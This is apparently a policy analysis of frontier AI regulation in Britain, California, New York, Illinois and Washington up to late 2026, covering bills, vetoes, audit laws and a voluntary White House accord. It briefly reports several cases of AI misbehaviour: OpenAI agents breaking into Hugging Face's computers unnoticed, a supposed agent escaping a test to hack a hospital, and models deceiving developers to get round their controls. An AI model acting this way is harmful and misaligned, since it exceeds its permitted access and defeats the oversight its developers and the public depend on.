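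Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. SB 53 didn't require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, so a federal reporting duty with a lower threshold would give the US government more to share. Adopting such a rule unilaterally takes away almost none of the United States' lead and makes a later agreement easier to reach.

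### Measuring what restraint costs

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by measuring how much Chinese progress depends on American discoveries. If Chinese models improved more slowly whenever American companies withheld their newest models, a pause in the United States would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was too short to show such an effect, but a longer delay might. Independent testers could then measure the gap between American and Chinese models before and after each new rule, using tasks that neither side had seen.

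To judge whether a small country's rules can reduce global risk, it would help to know whether developers respond to one government's test or rule by changing a model everywhere or only by changing what they sell in that country. To test whether an agreement could be verified, the United States and China could each hide a training run in one data centre and let inspectors look for it. If the inspectors missed it, or needed access that neither military would allow, a verified pause would not yet be possible. If they found it within weeks, the main practical objection to a mutual pause would be much weaker.

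## The United Kingdom: a promised bill repeatedly postponed

Before the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced the bill. In 2025 people inside the party said ministers feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By the autumn of 2026 ministers took the danger from AI much more seriously, and their main argument was that no country could deal with it alone.

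### A short bill about testing

Labour wanted to fill a gap that the previous government had left on purpose. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the 2025 paper on British AI regulation, traces the gap to a "pro-innovation" strategy of 2022, under which existing regulators would lightly regulate the uses of AI and nobody would regulate its development. After ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the body that is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and hosted the Bletchley summit, but it still placed no duties on frontier developers. The paper recommends a regulator for the most advanced AI development that would apply broad principles and could adapt as the technology changed.

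Labour's commitment became vaguer once it was in office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the laws the government planned to pass, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models and listed no AI bill. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate in the coming year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Ministers had in mind a short bill requiring developers to give their largest models to AISI for testing.

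The law would have been mild, since the reported plan required developers to submit their models for testing but not to pass the test. Companies that already let AISI test their models would mainly have lost the freedom to refuse. They would have been unlikely to leave Britain over a test they were already taking voluntarily, so any loss of attractiveness would have come mostly from fear of stricter duties later.

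### Two explanations for the delay

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The newspaper repeated this explanation in June.

Other events that February fit the sources' account. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit. Three days later the government dropped the word "safety" from AISI's name and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Still, the sources were anonymous, and people who wanted the bill had a reason to blame Trump for its absence. Their account is good evidence of what some people in the party believed, but weaker evidence of how ministers weighed their reasons.

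In public, ministers gave different reasons, saying they were still committed to legislation but needed to refine and consult on it. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, and this bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech. The government was then in a long dispute with the House of Lords, where peers wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. Ministers could use a wider bill to settle that dispute.

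The dispute over copyright would slow a wide bill, but Parliament could have passed a narrow bill on testing separately. Combining the two tied a testing duty that few companies had much reason to resist to one of the most bitter arguments in British technology policy. Concerns about competitiveness explain the narrow bill's delay better than copyright does, although ministers may sincerely have wanted to settle everything at once.

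Outside critics had reached a similar view by October 2025. Witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government put economic growth and the industry's commercial interests first, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. One of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, cited polls in which the public ranked fairness and safety above economic gains, the speed of innovation and international competition. If he was right, pressure from voters does not explain why ministers held back on legislation.

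### Parliament asks for a law

The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, narrow or comprehensive. Within months, two select committees and a group of backbenchers had asked for legislation, but they wanted very different laws.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report is best known for proposing prior approval and compulsory testing, but it also criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses are often less powerful and less able to find a fault. The committee recognised that the government had taken important steps on national security risks, but thought its overall approach had concentrated on growth. When the government replied on 20 November, it still had no frontier bill before Parliament.

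Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, had also introduced his own bill on 8 September. His Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

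Sobel's bill had little chance without the government's help. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill hardly any time afterwards. Its second reading was due on Friday 13 November. On such Fridays other backbench bills usually have priority, and a single MP can block a bill that comes up after debating time has run out. Campaigners mainly use the Ten Minute Rule to show how much support an idea has.

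The competitiveness argument is strongest against a ban like Sobel's. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Google could move the forbidden research to California, where it would be just as dangerous. The letter's signatories partly answered this by asking for "a coalition of the willing" as well as a domestic law. A British ban would then be a first step towards an agreement, and its value would depend on whether other countries followed.

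The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted something closer to Labour's original plan, but broader. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British arrangements for frontier AI. AISI has no statutory right to see a model, and no law requires a developer to report a serious incident or lets the state stop a release. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. AISI cannot make a company act if they disagree about whether a model is safe.

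The committee also disputed that safety and growth conflict. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. If a law increased that gain by 5%, the increase would be worth up to £1.9 billion a year. That is several times the $450 million a year that Britain would lose if 10% of its private AI investment went elsewhere, although output and investment are not directly comparable. But this argument assumes that a frontier safety law would increase trust and therefore adoption, and nobody has measured how large that effect would be.

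### Narayan's factory inspectors

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has kept the option of a law open without proposing one. He has declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not look to law alone. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. He argued that Parliament's first laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that conditions began to improve in 1833, when it appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that governments need expert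 institutions as well as laws, and named AISI as one.

The comparison is a good argument against passing a law that nobody can enforce. But an Act of Parliament created the factory inspectors and gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has the expertise but not that right. The example therefore supports the short bill that Labour postponed at least as well as it supports waiting.

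Narayan's other argument was that the hardest problems cross borders. Developers elsewhere distribute increasingly capable models openly, so Britain cannot isolate itself from them. He was also proud of acting at home, by banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women without their consent and by announcing a social media ban for children under 16. Both measures apply to foreign companies, so ministers evidently think British law can reach beyond British firms. But these harms differ from a catastrophe, because a rule on intimate images protects people in Britain whatever other countries do.

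### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

Burnham took office with little interest in AI. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), wrote that it seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. He admitted to MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

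He made that admission before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that he had come with a prepared announcement. He read out AISI's warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and told MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He insisted that he did not want to alarm anyone, and spoke at some length about the gains he expected in health research and productivity. He also credited his predecessor Sunak with founding AISI.

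Burnham then set out four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails. He wants the G20 countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host in November 2027. Each corresponds to at least one gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had found in Britain's own arrangements twelve days earlier.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | Related gap in Britain |
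|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No power to restrict or halt a model |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No compulsory incident reporting |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories | No legal right of access to models, and no independent check on safety claims |
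| AI for good | Good actors get the benefits and bad actors don't get the models | Weak safeguards before a developer publishes a model it can't recall |

Parliament could close most of these gaps for models sold in Britain without waiting for the G20. Byrne, whose committee had identified them, welcomed the principles but asked whether the laboratories would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which the prime minister answered that leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed", and described the four principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails.

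The measures he announced did not include a frontier AI bill. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only legislation 10 Downing Street mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

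That bill should make attacks less damaging, but it places duties on the organisations under attack. If a developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a British hospital's computers, the hospital, not the developer, would have to report the attack. The bill might not have covered the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, because the government has promised only to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

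### A new reason or the old one?

Between July and November, the government changed its account of the danger more than its plans for legislation. Ministers now give a different reason for not having a frontier AI statute. That reason could be sincere, or it could be the competitiveness argument restated in more respectable terms.

There is good evidence that it is sincere. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the business committee acknowledged. Burnham's principles would also place real demands on those companies, including prompt incident reports and outside experts in their laboratories. A prime minister whose main concern was pleasing AI companies would probably have asked for less. Burnham is also not simply following Washington, as ministers reportedly wished to do in 2025. Trump posted in September that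 the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which WSOC-TV contrasts with Burnham's warning.

The companies' positions have also changed. OpenAI now asks for mandatory rules in the United States, and Burnham reports that the laboratories want governments to intervene. Ministers therefore have less reason than in 2025 to fear that a modest law would drive the companies away.

Other evidence suggests continuity, since large companies were already calling for international rules, and praising Britain's light approach, before the government became alarmed. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that in February 2026 executives from Microsoft and Meta told the human rights committee that they wanted more harmonised global standards. Meta's representative called the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach".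 A company can sincerely prefer a single set of rules and still find it convenient that negotiations take years.

Meta's representative also told the committee that the company doesn't build separate models for different countries. A fix Meta made after a British test would therefore reach users everywhere, which weakens the claim that Britain can achieve nothing alone. But Meta could instead withhold the model from Britain, as it withheld some from the EU in 2024, and ministers who worry about access to new products have to take that possibility seriously.

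Waiting for an agreement can also have the same effect as aligning with Trump. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block an agreement or insist on a weak one. If Britain will not legislate until there is an agreement, an American refusal could delay British rules indefinitely, even if no minister is thinking about competitiveness.

The international argument is convincing against Sobel's ban but much less so against the short bill of 2024. AISI can already test models without a treaty, and a legal right to do so would protect it if companies stopped cooperating, as some reports in September suggested OpenAI and Anthropic might. Something else must explain why ministers have not revived that bill. They may still worry about making the UK less attractive to AI companies, or fear that compulsion would damage AISI's good relations with them. The parliamentary timetable may also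 be too crowded. The Guardian's sources described ministers' thinking under Keir Starmer, so they are poor evidence of Burnham's motives, and the public record does not show which explanation is correct.

The order of events matters because the technology may advance in the meantime. The Straits Times reports that Burnham conceded the world could not put off action until the November 2027 summit. The proposed standards could take effect sooner, but only for companies that choose to follow them. Some might, given that Anthropic announced on the day Burnham gave evidence that it would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV.

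Parliament would still have to pass an Act to make an agreement binding on companies, because in Britain a treaty cannot by itself place duties on them. If ministers began drafting the Act only after the summit, the duties could hardly apply before 2028, four years after the manifesto and not long before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029.

Ministers could shorten the delay by legislating in two stages. A bill could immediately give AISI its right of access and require incident reports, then let ministers bring stricter duties into force when other countries adopted similar ones. Britain might have to amend the law if the compact turned out differently. But the government would have tested its own guardrails before asking the rest of the G20 to accept them. If Trump refused to sign the compact in Manchester, Britain would still have the access and reporting rules,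 which don't depend on other countries.

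## California, New York and Illinois: from a vetoed bill to enacted laws

While British ministers were postponing their bill, California, followed by New York and Illinois, passed frontier AI laws. California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers the same subject with the same computing threshold but omits the duties that would have limited which models a company could release. By November 2026 Newsom's administration was recommending several of the duties he had rejected two years earlier.

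### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some costly modifications of them. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the bill would have covered companies that did business in California, even if they were based elsewhere.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as Digital Trends quotes the bill. Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance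 every year. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers.

Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the Attorney General. He could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

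Supporters quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* thought the bill modest, saying it required roughly what leading companies had already promised the White House. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the veto line by line on his blog thezvi, summarised most of the required policies as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". His summary is fair to the protocol but leaves out the duty of care. A company could have followed its own policy exactly and still lost in court if a judge decided the policy wasn't careful enough.

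### Newsom's reasons

In the third paragraph of *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry", and he did not warn that the companies might leave.

Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He mentioned innovation in only two clauses, one in the middle of this argument and one near the end. He agreed with Senator Wiener, the bill's author, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

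Newsom's two complaints about size call for different changes. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more models, and if large models mostly do harmless things, it should cover less of what they do. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener mocked Newsom's claim that the bill went too far and also not far enough, but a threshold can have both faults at once. Newsom offered no better criterion, however. He wanted the law to follow a system's actual risks, and the usual way to learn those is to test the model, which SB 1047 would have required developers to do.

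Newsom had spoken more plainly about competitiveness at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, twelve days before the veto. He said that signing the wrong AI bills could seriously damage the state's competitive position within a few years, and he worried that SB 1047 would have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Michigan Public (2024) connected the veto with the global AI race, a reading that fits these remarks better than it fits the letter.

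SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, is the best evidence of which reason for the veto mattered. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, applies regardless of how customers use the model, and adds a revenue test that is even less related to danger. If size had been the decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers, so the burden on the industry probably explains most of the veto and the size argument explains little. A more generous reading is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duty attached to it is light, but that also makes the burden the deciding factor. His request for evidence may explain some of the rest, since he received an expert report between the two bills.

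Newsom has since used the figure of 32 companies to argue the opposite. He repeated it in the preamble to a September 2026 order (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026), where he claimed that California's record proved that growth is "fully compatible" with regulation. The figure hasn't changed since before SB 53, so it is poor evidence of the law's effects.

### The working group and its idea of evidence

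On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help shape the next rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024), so the group's conclusions were hard to dismiss as the work of people who had always wanted a law.

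The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It argued that a state that wants evidence should make developers disclose it, because they know far more about their models than anyone else does. It cited tobacco companies, which had publicly denied harms they knew about. Opponents of SB 1047 had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. The group favoured published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

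The group also accepted a wider range of evidence, including history, modelling and simulations as well as experiments. This matters for catastrophes because nobody can observe one in advance. The group concluded that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even in the three months since its draft.

All this made the catastrophic-risk argument easier for a cautious governor to accept, since he had to believe only that serious harm was plausible and that outsiders lacked the facts. It also postponed the question of what a developer must do once a model is found to be dangerous, which SB 1047 was meant to settle. The group took no position on particular bills.

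### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

Wiener's SB 53 began in early 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and he rewrote it in July to follow the group's report. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Legislature had also passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, so the main obstacle was getting the governor's approval.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Change |
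|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Cost test replaced |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No; the plan describes any use of third parties | Dropped |
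| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | Dropped |
| New state board | Board of Frontier Models | No; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, but narrower |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, if the state funds it | Kept |
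| Public report with each new model | No | Yes | Added |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months | Added |

SB 1047 would have created a duty of care that a court could enforce. SB 53 dropped that duty and mentions due care only in its findings, where the Legislature wrote that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (reproduced in ETO AGORA).

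SB 53 narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report, as well as changing the deadlines. Under SB 1047 a developer would have had to report any incident that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, for instance because a model had acted without a user's request or because important controls had failed. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require a death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold. It might well have required a report under SB 1047, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that it made a critical harm more likely.

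SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train a model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computation, that would have meant up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But SB 1047 allowed these fines only if the violation had already caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan, even if no harm follows.

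The catastrophic-risk argument partly succeeded in California. The state now has a statute that names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes in its findings, and holds developers accountable for what they publish about those risks. But SB 1047's central idea was that the state could hold a developer to a standard the developer had not written. Wiener gave that up to get a law, so the statute is weaker than SB 1047 in substance as well as less severe.

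### New York's amendment and Illinois's audits

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2025, New York's legislature approved a stronger version of the RAISE Act that still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026.

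| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
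| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| In force | – | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

Hochul's changes show a drawback of states copying each other's laws. Once California had settled for disclosure, companies could ask why New York should demand more, and a governor who wanted to stay attractive to them could offer California's text. New York still kept its faster reporting deadline and set up an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The new office may matter more than the fines. California, by contrast, sends its incident reports to an agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes.

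Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring annual independent audits. Its SB 315 starts them in 2028, two years earlier than an early version of California's SB 53 would have. Developers normally write one safety framework for the whole country, so an auditor who checks it for Illinois is largely checking it for Californians too. The results could help California's Attorney General if he can get them, because he can sue a company that breaks its framework but has few ways to detect violations.

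The state laws are not yet uniform. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds growing agreement on the outlines but continued disagreement over key definitions and scope. A developer still has to work out separately which incidents it must report in each state.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California legislated on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires companies to be audited. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 covers anyone who offers audits of compliance with state law. These auditors must register with the state, keep their records for ten years and stay out of any audit in which they have a financial interest. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible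 for the work under review at the audited company during the previous 12 months. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in California without registering. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer their cases to the Attorney General.

SB 813 creates an optional higher grade, the *independent verification organisation*, for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. To encourage companies to get audits, the bill makes the fact that a company had one "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if someone sues over harm from a model. This probably helps a company with a clean result, but it could hurt one that ignored a fault its auditor found. A developer that expects to do badly therefore has a reason not to order an audit, so voluntary audits may mostly cover careful companies.

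Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the public could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but these two laws still allow it to. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained to legislators that they were creating a Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by letting companies reuse audits done under other recognised standards, once someone has checked for gaps.

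Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditors' registry by 1 December 2027, a month before Illinois's audit year begins.

### Why these laws passed

SB 1047 had already exempted most small companies. Wiener kept stressing this, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) notes, but opponents still feared for start-ups. SB 53's $500 million revenue test is easier to defend because a founder can immediately see that the main duties don't apply to her. But it also exempts well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded to build safe superintelligent AI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would still be exempt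 from SB 53's main duties and civil penalties. The Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day need another law.

Putting disclosure before liability mattered more, because a company can accept a duty to publish its plan without accepting that a jury may later judge it. Other states could then copy California's wording, which kept down the extra cost of each new law.

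Developers' attitudes changed as the duties became lighter. Anthropic gave SB 1047 hesitant support in 2024 and found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", but it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later supported both audit bills. The developers' acceptance made signing easier for Newsom, though some opposition continued. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president helps finance, chose the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

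### Too weak?

Critics can point out that SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A retreat like Anthropic's from its pledge to pause would therefore be lawful if the company explained it. The state must keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk out of public records, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. As a result, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a framework is good or whether the developer follows it.

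Defenders reply that Newsom vetoed the stricter bill in 2024, so SB 53 should be compared with having no law. They can also argue that it made companies' promises enforceable, protected the employees best placed to notice a breach, and made a second law easier to pass. California did pass its audit laws within a year. The reply is right about the politics of 2025 but less convincing about how much the public has learned through the law since. Much of the pressure for further legislation came from the attack on Hugging Face, which the two companies involved disclosed themselves. If both had kept quiet, the public would not have learned of it through SB 53.

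Attorney General Rob Bonta has tried to use older law against the same conduct. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a court, rather than the Legislature, may impose something close to SB 1047's duty of care on developers. Bonta also had a financial reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus.

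The state also published a report that week, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom had ordered in September. According to the official summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, and gain powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. When Newsom asked for the report, CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out that a "kill switch" revives a duty from SB 1047. The new version is stronger because the state could order a shutdown, while SB 1047 only required developers to be able to switch a model off.

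To use the proposed power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The power would not have stopped the attack in July, because OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion. Better monitoring would have helped more, and the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The report also proposes cutting the usual deadline for reporting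 serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

These proposals lack most of the features that helped SB 53 pass. The state would write the standards, and developers have not agreed to them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto them.

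## The US federal government: pre-emption, a voluntary accord and competing bills

Congress could override most of these state laws with a single statute, and the White House has wanted it to since 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had refused to ban state AI laws outright but had not passed a federal frontier law to replace them. President Trump responded to the summer's incidents mainly with an agreement that no court can enforce. In November, voters elected a Congress that will probably be more willing to regulate AI, though Trump can veto its bills.

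### Attempts to stop the states

Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on his first day back in office. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which made a lead over rivals the aim of federal policy. The plan recommended removing rules that slowed AI and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to check frontier models for national security risks, but it proposed no binding safety duties for the companies that build those models.

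House Republicans had already tried to block state laws by statute in May 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax bill. Backers said this would create a unified national framework, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a 10-year AI regulation freeze is dangerous*, but the moratorium came with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objecting that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

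In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and offered to shorten it to five years. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. Some Republican critics were more concerned with preserving state laws that protect children and musicians than with catastrophic risk.

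Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some of those states' broadband money, and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding the state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier laws after this one. In 2026 the White House proposed overriding state laws on frontier risk, but Congress has not enacted the proposal.

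### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration had begun to take testing more seriously before the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026 it expanded its voluntary testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from pursuing rapid innovation without guardrails. Soon afterwards Trump signed an order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. In August officials showed a draft of the vetting process to a group of companies but had no plans to publish it (Fortune, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes discontent among smaller laboratories. A secret process can favor the companies that have seen it, even though the policy is meant to help American firms compete.

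On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
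- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident or to hold back a dangerous model. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text says that some of this might later become law.

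A signatory could still unintentionally give these promises some legal force by copying the four layers into its published safety framework, because SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

The Accord addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred at OpenAI, which did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A team that regularly checked the company's monitoring might have caught the gap. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it, so the board committee, which hears directly from the team and the auditor, is probably the most useful of the four layers.

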